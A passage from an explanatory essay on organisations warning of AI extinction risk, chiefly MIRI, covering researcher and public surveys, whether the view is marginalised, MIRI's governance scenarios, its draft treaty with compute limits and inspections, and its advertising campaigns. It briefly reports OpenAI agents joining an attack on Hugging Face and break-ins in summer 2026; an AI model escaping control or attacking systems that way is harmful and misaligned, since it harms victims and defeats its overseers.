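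A ban on superintelligence forbids a particular result but lets companies build more capable general AI up to some limit. It is easier to support because it takes away nothing that anyone already has. The limit is hard to set because there is no agreed test for superintelligence, and if AI systems take over the work of AI research, a company might cross the limit before it or any regulator noticed. Someone who accepts the fifth step of the book's argument would therefore want the limit set well below the danger, and the lower the limit, the more the ban resembles a halt. People already mix up the names. In September 2026, Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence, while Exame called his proposal a request for a pause.

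Pacing makes most sense to somebody like Ana, who thinks more time would let researchers make a fairly small risk smaller. Ben would accept pacing as better than a race, but if superintelligence is 90% likely to kill everyone whenever it arrives, delaying it by two years mostly gives people two more years to live.

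## Whether it is a minority view, and whether it is marginalised

Campaigners and their critics often count support for different claims when they argue about how many AI researchers "agree". A person may think that the risk of extinction deserves serious attention without thinking extinction likely, or may think it likely but doubt that a worldwide halt is the right remedy. Support for these three claims differs between AI researchers, AI safety specialists and the public. A claim is a minority view within a particular group if fewer than half of that group's members accept it.

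### AI researchers

Most of the evidence on AI researchers' views comes from Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, who has surveyed them four times since 2016. Her team invites every author it can reach from a set of leading AI conferences and journals, and pays them to answer. The latest survey ran in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the team sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It kept 1,580 replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

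In the main question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

Most researchers accept that the danger deserves attention, at least when the question is broad. In the 2024 survey, 72% wanted more or much more AI safety research. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 answers, also a 10% response rate. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated", so at least a fifth of the sample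 agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a person can take a danger seriously and still think that campaigners exaggerate it.

Support is lower when people are asked about the danger that worries MIRI. Grace's team asked how much concern various scenarios for the next thirty years deserved. Portfolio reports that 83% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, but only 46% did for powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, just 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer.

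The pessimistic view is clearly a minority view among AI researchers. Anyone who thinks the catastrophe more likely than not should have given a probability above 50%, and only 26% of respondents gave even 25% or more. This doesn't fully settle the matter, because the question left open whether anyone will build superintelligence. In the 2023 survey, Grace's team came closer by telling respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, and only about one in ten put 25% or more on extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

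Researchers don't seem to have very firm numbers in mind. In 2023 their mean probability for extremely bad outcomes was 9%, but it was 16.2% when the team asked directly about extinction or disempowerment. The first figure should be higher, since "extremely bad" covers extinction and other outcomes too, and the question assumed very capable AI. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys, Grace concedes that experts' predictions are often inconsistent when the wording changes. She also discusses a 2023 experiment by Ezra Karger and co-authors, who gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than usual. Grace doubts that this would happen widely, because someone who believes the risk is minuscule would more naturally type 0% or 1% than 5%.

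Support for a halt looks smaller still. In the 2024 survey, respondents chose which worldwide pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. A faster pace was the choice of 34%, a slower pace of 34%, and the current pace of 29%. "Much slower", the closest option to a halt, was chosen by 9%, up from 5% in 2023.

Those answers predate the events of 2026, and a small survey taken that autumn suggests more support for slowing down. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the most powerful models and 15.7% wanted a temporary suspension, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, apparently describing the same survey, accurately reported that more than half favoured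 "slowing or stopping", but most of that group wanted only to slow down, and the rest wanted only a temporary stop. Still, 48.5% of respondents expected AI to have a fairly or very good effect on humanity in the long run, and 9.7% expected an extremely negative one, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

About nine in ten of the people Grace's team contacted in 2024 did not answer, so worried researchers might have been more likely to take part. Grace has good evidence from the 2023 survey that such a bias did not produce the result. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as the whole group, 5%.

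A more serious gap is that a survey of published authors probably misses many of the people who build the leading systems, because their companies publish less than they used to. Palisade Research has filmed interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about half, and DeepMind's Neel Nanda puts it at 10% or more. But Palisade found its twelve speakers through its own contacts, and one of them is its founder, Jeffrey Ladish. The interviews show that some insiders are pessimists, but they do not show how many.

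### One survey, opposite headlines

Aaron Scher of MIRI told the Washington State broadcaster TVW in *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median AI researcher sees "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". He did not mention disempowerment, which may account for much of the 10%. Grace warns that simplifying the result to a "risk of extinction" can mislead. Some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments, and she has some evidence that literal extinction is only a small part of what they have in mind.

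Someone who wanted to reassure the public could truthfully use the same median to report that the typical AI researcher gives humanity a 90% chance of avoiding both extinction and disempowerment. A campaigner could just as truthfully report that most AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more.

The contrast was sharper in 2023, when the median was 5% and between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least 10%. Suppose, for example, that eleven researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50 and 55%. The median is 5%, and five of the eleven answers are 10% or more. One newspaper could report that the typical expert is 95% confident there will be no catastrophe, and another that nearly half of experts see at least a one-in-ten chance of one. The mean is about 16% because a few high answers pull it up, although only one researcher thinks a catastrophe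 is more likely than not.

Suppose the sixth researcher switches from 5% to 10%. The median doubles and "nearly half" becomes "most", but the mean rises by less than half a percentage point. Something similar probably happened between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, when the median on the main question doubled from 5% to 10% but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

Another easy mistake is to combine surveys about different disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts, surveyed in late 2025, gave 18 of 24 AI risks a greater than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. But a catastrophe there could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, both far short of extinction.

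### AI safety specialists

People who work on AI safety are much more worried. On a five-point scale, the safety researchers in Field's sample averaged 4.71 for the statement that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. They averaged 1.57 for the statement that such risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, mostly from one Cambridge fellowship.

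A larger group answered questions in February 2026, before a summit for leaders in the field of existential risk. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. About a quarter gave 50% or more, and nine people gave 70% or more. The pessimistic view therefore appears to be a minority view even in this group, though the question, like Grace's, was not conditional on someone building superintelligence. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

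Specialists know the arguments better than most people, but they also chose the field, often because the arguments had already convinced them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how strong such self-selection can be. Before a public event at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of AI-caused extinction or severe disempowerment between 40% and 60%. The question was adapted from one on which AI researchers had given a median of 5%. The wording and dates also differed, but much of the gap probably reflects who attends such an event. Readers of the summit results also complained that most of the guests came from one intellectual circle, distinct from those around MIRI and PauseAI. If so, the summit figures could understate pessimism among specialists as a whole.

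The summit's organisers did not ask about a halt. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample thought people should build AGI "eventually, but not soon". MIRI could accept that answer, since it wants humanity to build superintelligence one day, but so could someone who wants only a two-year pause.

### The public

Americans sound more pessimistic than AI researchers do. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) discusses an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults, in which 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. It is doubtful that this makes the pessimistic view a majority view, because "somewhat likely" may mean 60% to one person and 15% to another, and the pollsters did not ask for a number.

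Public opinion is clearer on the pace of development. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC found in October 2026 that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, add that about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, cited similar figures after the November elections, with 67% saying AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly.

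CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which covers a September 2026 poll, reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

The worry extends beyond the United States. In an online poll of 1,800 Russian adults in November 2026, 59% said fears that AI could escape human control were justified and 31% said they were exaggerated, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ*. People over 60 were more likely to find the fears justified (68%) than people under 30 (49%).

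| Claim | AI researchers | AI safety specialists | US public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk deserves serious attention | Majority: 77% say researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (Field). Just under half for badly aimed AI in particular: 46% (Portfolio) | Large majority: average agreement of 4.71 out of 5, about ten people (Field) | Majority: about 80% call human control of AI very or extremely important (Ortutay and Sanders) |
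| Extinction or loss of control is more likely than not | Minority: at most 26% (Portfolio) | Probably a minority: median of 25% among 59 summit guests | Unclear: 53% say "somewhat" or "very" likely (SmarterArticles) |
| The world needs a halt | Minority: 9% prefer "much slower" progress (Portfolio) | Unknown: most in a tiny sample say AGI "eventually, but not soon" (Field) | Probably a minority: people want to slow AI, not stop it (CBS News) |

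### When a view is marginalised

A view is marginalised if it gets less of a hearing than its support or evidence warrants. Few people believe the earth is flat, and they get little airtime, but the evidence doesn't entitle them to more, so their view is a minority one but not marginalised. A majority view can also be marginalised if the people who make decisions disregard it.

By this definition, Americans who want AI to develop more slowly have a better claim to be marginalised than MIRI does. They make up about two-thirds of the population, yet President Trump opposes slowing down. Wiblin called government policy and voters' stated wishes "massively out of sync". But he also thought AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the voters' backlash in November, and politicians may reasonably attend first to what voters care about most. Not all of these Americans share MIRI's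 fears. A Minnesota truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was self-driving trucks taking his job.

In her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker argues that a speaker suffers "testimonial injustice" when prejudice leads listeners to give that speaker less credibility than they should. Her main examples concern race and gender, where the same prejudice affects a person in many parts of life. She also allows for narrower cases, such as journal referees with a dogmatic prejudice against a particular research method. Listeners who make an honest mistake about a speaker's reliability do not commit this injustice.

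MIRI could claim something like the narrower kind of marginalisation if AI researchers dismissed its arguments because of who made them or how they sounded. Field's results offer some support. Most respondents (63%) had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew little more than the name, so they can hardly have given arguments based on it a fair hearing. The least concerned people were also the least familiar with such ideas. But lack of concern may instead cause the unfamiliarity, since researchers who find the subject silly have little reason to read about it. The larger 2023 survey also counts against the idea that researchers are unconcerned because they don't know the arguments. AI Impacts notes that people who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave answers similar to everyone else's, or only somewhat higher. In the same survey, 55% of those asked attributed other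 people's concerns about AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

It is hard to say whether MIRI was marginalised. For most of the time since it began asking for a halt in 2023, hardly any politicians supported one. Yet MIRI had rich donors, famous endorsers and a bestselling book, and its chief executive had taken part in a Senate forum. People gave MIRI a hearing, though they may have found it unconvincing. The halt was not marginalised relative to its support, because few researchers and probably a minority of voters wanted one, and MIRI should have expected roughly the weak political backing it got.

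Anyone who calls MIRI marginalised because it gets less attention than the evidence warrants must first decide that MIRI is right, so this test doesn't help people who are trying to stay neutral. A reader who finds all five steps of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument nearly certain will conclude that governments have disgracefully neglected it, while one who thinks developers will learn from intermediate systems may conclude that MIRI has had more attention than it earned.

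The milder claim, that extinction risk deserves serious attention, has a better case for being called marginalised, at least in the past. AI Impacts points out that people often assumed or stated that nobody working in AI worried about it. But in 2016, years before most politicians had heard of the subject, the median researcher already gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance. It would be hard to call the claim marginalised now. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes the question as having moved from the margins to mainstream scientific and policy debate. The estimate has even become something of a convention. When researchers put Grace's question to 241 language models, the median answer was 10%, probably in part because the models' training data included the published surveys.

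### Whether the warnings crowd out other people

Some critics think the organisations warning of extinction marginalise people whom AI already harms, by drawing attention away from them. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, summarise this criticism as the claim that existential risk is a diversion from more imminent dangers such as misinformation and labour market disruption.

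Fricker's account gives this charge some force. Her main examples are much closer to a Black man whom police arrest on a faulty face-recognition match, discounting his denials, than to a well-connected nonprofit. He probably also lacks donors and a publicist. But this shows only that he deserves a better hearing. The critics also need to show that he would get one if MIRI stopped issuing warnings.

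Public opinion shows little sign that concern about one AI risk displaces concern about others. Americans want the government to protect workers about as much as they want it to keep AI under human control, and AI researchers in 2024 worried more about false information than about misaligned AI. But legislators' time and donors' money are more limited than concern, so some risks could still crowd out others there, even if the public worries about them all.

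To test the charge, researchers could take a burst of news about extinction, such as the one-sentence statement of May 2023 or Coxon's resignation in September 2026, and compare the number of hearings, grants and articles about present harms that followed with the number they would have expected otherwise. Shares alone can mislead. If newspapers went from 100 articles a month about harm from AI, 10 of them about extinction, to 300, with 100 about extinction, the share about other harms would fall from 90% to 67%, but their number would rise from 90 to 200. The critics would be right only if the number fell, or at least grew more slowly than it would have without the warnings. Similarly, donations for work on extinction took money from people harmed by AI only if donors would otherwise have given it to help them, rather than spending it on something else, such as malaria nets.

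MIRI might complain that people discount its arguments because of their source. To test this, researchers could show reviewers the same argument for extinction risk, attributed to MIRI for some and to a university for others, and ask how convincing it was. Lower ratings under MIRI's name would show that reviewers do this, though it would take a further study to tell whether they were prejudiced or had reasonable doubts about MIRI's record. Grace did something loosely similar in 2022, when she sent out survey invitations under various affiliations, including Oxford's and MIRI's. According to AI Impacts, the affiliation made no systematic difference to how many people replied. But this wasn't a careful experiment, and it measured willingness to answer a survey rather than whether people found an argument convincing.

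Both complaints could be true, because the companies building AI also compete for the attention of legislators and the press. Evidence could at least narrow the dispute. Koçak and colleagues used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast, and found that disagreements over existential risk arose mainly from forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, not from values. Pessimistic views were well represented on the podcast, where guests reached 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and 87 optimistic ones.

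## The public roles these organisations take

An organisation that warns of extinction may both publish research and buy advertisements, and people have different reasons to believe the research than the advertisements. Most of what these groups do in public falls into six roles.

| Role | Audience | Why the audience might believe it | What would discredit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Other specialists | They can check the methods and data | Errors, hidden results, a conclusion chosen in advance |
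| Expert adviser | Officials, legislators, executives | It knows things they don't, and is candid about the limits | Leaving out facts that count against the advice |
| Drafter of policy | Government lawyers and negotiators | The text would achieve its purpose | A loophole, or a cost that the drafter hid |
| Public teacher | People new to the subject | The account is clear and accurate | Teaching a disputed claim as a settled one |
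| News publisher | Regular readers | The reports are accurate and cover what matters | Ignoring news that hurts the publisher's cause |
| Campaigner | Voters and, through them, politicians | It is sincere and has many supporters | Misleading claims, or supporters who don't turn up |

MIRI has taken all six roles. False statements would harm it in any of them, but one-sidedness would harm it only in some. People don't expect an advertisement to present the other side's case, but an official who learned that an adviser had withheld it would have good reason to stop listening.

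### Research: four scenarios for governing AI

MIRI's technical governance team does research in the ordinary sense, and had six papers at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Its broadest work is the agenda built around the off switch. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, listed about 400 open questions and sorted them under four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI. (Peter Barnett of MIRI is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.)

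In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the off switch and later use it to stop frontier development until researchers have good reason to think it can safely resume, which might take decades. In the US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and control its development everywhere. Barnett and Scher take this plan from Amodei and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. Light-Touch is roughly the present arrangement, in which companies compete under little regulation. In Threat of Sabotage, countries hold each other back by threatening to disrupt any project that gets too far ahead. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and his co-authors proposed a similar idea in 2025.

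Barnett and Scher rated the risks of each:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Barnett and Scher found only Off Switch and Halt acceptable. An American project would have to stay ahead of its rivals without provoking a war, solve alignment during a race, and then keep anyone from using it to seize power. In their view, Light-Touch can't last, because governments will step in once AI matters enough to their armies and economies. Meanwhile, companies may release models that help terrorists make biological weapons, which are easier to use than to defend against. Mutual sabotage works only while each country can see into the others' projects and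 disrupt them, so security would have to keep terrorists out while still letting rival governments in.

The ratings are the two researchers' own judgement and are not based on probabilities. The "high" for loss of control depends on their belief that superintelligence built soon would by default take power from humanity. A reader who expects alignment to go well would rate that risk much lower for the American project, and might prefer that project. Barnett and Scher also list "difficult to implement" as a drawback of a halt, but its low scores assume that countries have already set one up. Someone deciding what to work for also needs to know how likely that is.

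The agenda is therefore partly an argument for a policy that MIRI had already chosen. Still, the answers to some of its questions could weaken the case for that policy. For instance, Barnett and Scher ask how viable it is to govern AI by controlling computing power. If it isn't very viable, a halt loses its main tool. Their case for building an off switch also doesn't depend on their case for using it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could still want governments to be able to stop AI development.

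### Drafting: how the international agreement would work

In November 2025 the team published a draft treaty to bring about a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) borrows heavily from arms control, above all from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The team calls its numbers best guesses, which negotiators would revise.

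The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors cannot safely test for that ability, so the limits apply to things they can count, mainly chips and computation.

Scher and colleagues want every country to join the agreement, but the United States and China would run it through an Executive Council. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let others carry on, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years, so the two would have to bring in or restrain everyone else. Members could buy and run AI chips under supervision, and non-members could not buy them. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

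Both council members would have to agree on any new policy, and either could veto decisions by the agreement's technical body. That body's director could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but only for thirty days without the council's approval. These rules protect both powers from surprises, but they would also let either power block a stricter limit when one became necessary.

**What training the agreement bars.** The draft measures training in FLOP, or floating-point operations, the individual sums that a computer performs.

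| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers report it in advance, use only approved techniques, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

The main limit is strict. For comparison, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, and people could go on using existing models.

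Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. This limit is twice the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, though Scher and colleagues say it might have to fall to eight. Governments would have 120 days to move these clusters into declared facilities and register them, but owners would keep their property. Governments would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction.

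Monitors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. The team thinks this is feasible because so few companies can make the chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them.

The chip limit reinforces the training limits. At a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. A small unmonitored cluster could therefore finish legal training runs quickly but would be very slow at illegal ones.

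To verify compliance, inspectors would have continuous access to the declared data centres, with tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. They could rerun jobs to check whether the operator had described them honestly. They could also insist on slow cables between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

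Counting chips is not enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train AI with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, work that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 chips could do it in a week. The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, into training spread across many small sites, and into faster AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

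Each country would punish violations of the research ban under its own laws. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. A footnote suggests that governments explore whether a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence should count as a crime against humanity.

Members would first respond to a breach with diplomacy and economic sanctions. In the conference version of the paper, Scher and colleagues add that countries could then turn to "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the work, which leaves room for sabotage and military force. In their notes on the draft, Scher and colleagues compare the danger of one superintelligence built outside the agreement to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange.

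The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems and agree on which methods work, and once there is a cautious, globally monitored project to build the technology.

### Whether it could work

Scher and colleagues concede that no government has the political will to sign. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as support grows, and they believe leaders who understood the danger would act. But people can understand the danger fairly well and still not want a halt. AI researchers know the technology better than political leaders do, and few of those in Grace's surveys wanted much slower progress.

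Cheating is a more technical worry. The team thinks investigators could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. It is unsure about 1,000, and expects a cluster of under 100 to be quite difficult to find. The legal limit is 16. By the arithmetic above, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would pass the banned level of training in about 12 days. The team set that level below what it considers dangerous, and the same cluster would need about three years to do a hundred times as much training, so this would not be an immediate catastrophe. But the margin shrinks as training methods improve, so the whole scheme depends on the research ban, which is probably the hardest part to enforce because an algorithm can fit on a laptop.

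Scher and colleagues argue that governments should not wait to stop, because nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous system. Once someone has trained one, inspectors have to control how people run it as well as how they train its successors. The draft mostly leaves existing models alone because, in August 2025, they did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. That leniency looks harder to defend after the OpenAI agents' break-ins of summer 2026, and a new draft would probably need stricter rules on running models.

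Some critics object to the powers that a halt would give to governments. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse the monitoring of researchers and data centres. They answer that the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people with unrivalled power. This reply works better on readers who expect alignment to succeed. It won't move those who share MIRI's view that superintelligence would kill everyone, but they need little persuading to support a halt.

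Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to a treaty proposal by Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, describes such plans as "unrealistic and ineffectual" and argues that they could deprive humanity of tools to make vaccines or deflect asteroids. MIRI's exemptions for specialised AI partly address this objection, but they don't preserve the benefits of more capable general systems. Scher and colleagues list the loss of those benefits among the drawbacks of their plan. They also reject a short pause during which AI systems would do the alignment research. They concede that it might work but call it an irresponsible gamble, because early systems might be too weak to solve the problem or too untrustworthy to rely on.

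### Advising: whether China would agree

Any official who read the draft would ask whether China would sign it. MIRI's memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, updated in October 2026, collects statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures. MIRI concludes from them that China has shown willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. This is useful to an American official who assumes that China would refuse to talk, but letting American inspectors approve training runs inside Chinese data centres is a far larger concession than talking. The memo's title also suggests that it selects encouraging statements, so an official would need other sources for discouraging ones.

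An adviser can also lose trust by using a figure imprecisely. Scher and colleagues tell governments that many experts see around a 10% chance of extinction, and they base much of their case on how unacceptable that would be. The figure actually covers extinction or disempowerment, and Scher made the same mistake on Washington State television. The argument would still hold if the figure were corrected, because permanent disempowerment is also a disaster, but an official who noticed the error might doubt their other claims.

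### Teaching the public and publishing news

MIRI believes that ordinary people can judge the main question for themselves. Its guide for supporters, *Take Action*, says that no one needs years of technical experience to see why rushing to build vastly smarter AI is a bad idea.

MIRI's work around the documentary *The AI Doc* is an example of this teaching. Two of its staff appear in the film, which MIRI didn't make, and it wrote questions and answers for filmgoers on points it wished the film had covered in more detail. The filmmakers told MIRI that they sold around 80,000 tickets in the first ten days. MIRI also asked supporters to post reviews and short videos to bring in more viewers, which is closer to campaigning than teaching.

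In *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, one of the institute's writers worries that readers will take lively prose for a sales pitch. The writer says that MIRI staff are "barely in the persuasion business at all" and simply present the facts as they understand them. The writer's examples are that water flows downhill, that enough enriched uranium in a pile goes critical, and that powerful AIs built with existing methods will pursue goals incompatible with human survival. Physicists agree about the uranium, but the claim about AI is the third step of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument and one of the most disputed. Although the writer may be entirely sincere, listing the three together gives readers a wrong idea of how much experts agree.

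In 2026 MIRI started AI StopWatch, a news and commentary publication that appears seven days a week, with a daily digest and a podcast version. Its writers cover jobs, robots, privacy and "slop" (low-quality AI output) as well as extinction. MIRI said in its newsletter that it hoped readers unaware of extinction risk would be more willing to consider its view of the long-term danger after reading its writers' honest opinions on other subjects.

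The wider coverage is partly a way to recruit. To its credit, MIRI says this openly in its newsletter, but a reader who comes for news about privacy may never see it. Subjects such as jobs also deserve coverage for their own sake, and many more people worry about them than about extinction. A publisher with a cause is best judged by whether it reports developments that weaken its case, such as an alignment method that works better than MIRI expected.

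The Center for AI Safety also publishes news, though less often. Its director, Hendrycks, writes the fortnightly *AI Safety Newsletter* with Laura Hiscott and others for readers with no technical background. The issue of 10 November 2026 covered the success in the US midterms of candidates who favoured AI regulation, and a clash over strategy among AI safety advocates.

### Campaigning: "Do not accept" and the march

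In November 2026 MIRI launched *Do not accept*, an advertising campaign made with the agency Don't Panic. Its premise is that AI companies have signed everybody up to terms that nobody agreed to. The campaign's website, donotaccept.ai, has a short film and a list of the supposed terms. One reads "You accept that our AIs are already escaping our control." In others, visitors "accept" that the companies don't understand how their systems work, that they keep breaking their safety commitments, that AI will very likely kill everyone, and that the companies can't stop because someone else might build it first. Visitors can add their names to say that they do not accept.

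In *rcc's Shortform*, the LessWrong user rcc (2026) welcomed the campaign but doubted that the film would convince anyone new to the subject. The film doesn't define superintelligence or give a reason for its claim that superintelligence threatens everything people love. rcc had no objection to emotional appeals, but complained that this one makes viewers feel bad about extinction, which they already dislike, and then asks them to oppose superintelligence without connecting the two. rcc compared the film to an advertisement that accuses scientists of trying to kill the viewer and gives a web address for the details.

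Caleb Biddulph replied that many people already distrust AI companies and know the idea of murderous AI from *The Terminator*, and that explanations can come after the emotion. Seth Herd thought almost any advertising was better than none, because having none suggests that few people care. The October 2025 YouGov poll partly supports Biddulph, since just over half the respondents already thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity and can make the missing connection themselves. It's less clear that a film that relies on viewers to make that connection will persuade the other half.

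MIRI does offer arguments on the website. Under the term about escaping control, it describes how about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under the term about broken commitments, it cites Anthropic's 2023 promise, dropped in 2026, to pause any development it couldn't make safe.

The claim that AI will "very likely kill everyone" has the weakest support. The first source listed for it is the one-sentence statement of 2023, whose signatories did not call extinction likely. Others include the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, an opinion poll and a United Nations report on the decline of wild species. None of these explains why AI would kill people, so rcc's objection to the film partly applies to the website too.

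In February, *Protect what's human* (Combs, 2026) described the Future of Life Institute's own $8 million campaign, which took a gentler approach. One advertisement asks whether children will grow up with friends, teachers and first dates, and another praises the hands that built America. The closing text asks viewers to "regulate AI". Megan Garcia, who sued Google and Character.ai after her son's suicide, endorsed the campaign. Viewers can follow the advertisements without knowing about superintelligence, but they may not realise that the institute wants to prohibit it.

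MIRI also asks supporters to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others pledge too. A march of 200 people would make the cause look weak, and people who expect a small crowd stay at home. The conditional pledge removes that worry, because nobody has to go unless 100,000 others have pledged. It doesn't guarantee a crowd of that size, since pledging is easy and some people may not come. If a third of the 100,000 came, about 33,000 people would march.

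On the same page, MIRI asks for an "international pause", although its researchers write about a halt that could last for decades. Some of the people who pledge may expect a much shorter one.

### Who does what

The other groups specialise more. ControlAI mainly advises legislators and campaigns among their constituents. It says it has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in four countries, and it credits its support from over 100 UK lawmakers partly to the thousands of messages they have received from the public. It also drafts policy. Miotti wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* in September 2026 that the group had shared a bill with congressional offices of both parties. The bill would prohibit superintelligence but let other AI development continue, including for defence. MIRI's draft has the same purpose but would stop much more, since it bans training on a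 scale that companies had already passed by 2025.

The Future of Life Institute is best at bringing together people who agree on little else. For its October 2025 statement against superintelligence, it recruited the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, partly to reach President Trump's supporters, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. It also endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. Other endorsers include ControlAI, PauseAI, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Such coalitions can show politicians broad support, but their members can agree only on fairly general demands.

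The AI Futures Project is closer to a pure research group, and its forecasts give the other groups a reason to act quickly. Barnett and Scher cite *AI 2027* when they write that many experts expect AI to surpass people at most mental tasks within a few years. The project's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, also gave the MIRI team feedback on the draft agreement, though the acknowledgements note that commenters don't necessarily endorse it. Using each other's work can save the groups effort, but it also makes agreement between two of them weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups.

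MIRI has chosen not to specialise. In *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a staff member wrote that the institute wants to try many "different weird things", each with a small chance of working, without having to justify every one exhaustively. This is a reasonable way to look for a tactic that works, but it makes MIRI harder to judge, because failures in one role can affect its reputation in the others.

### Researcher and campaigner at once

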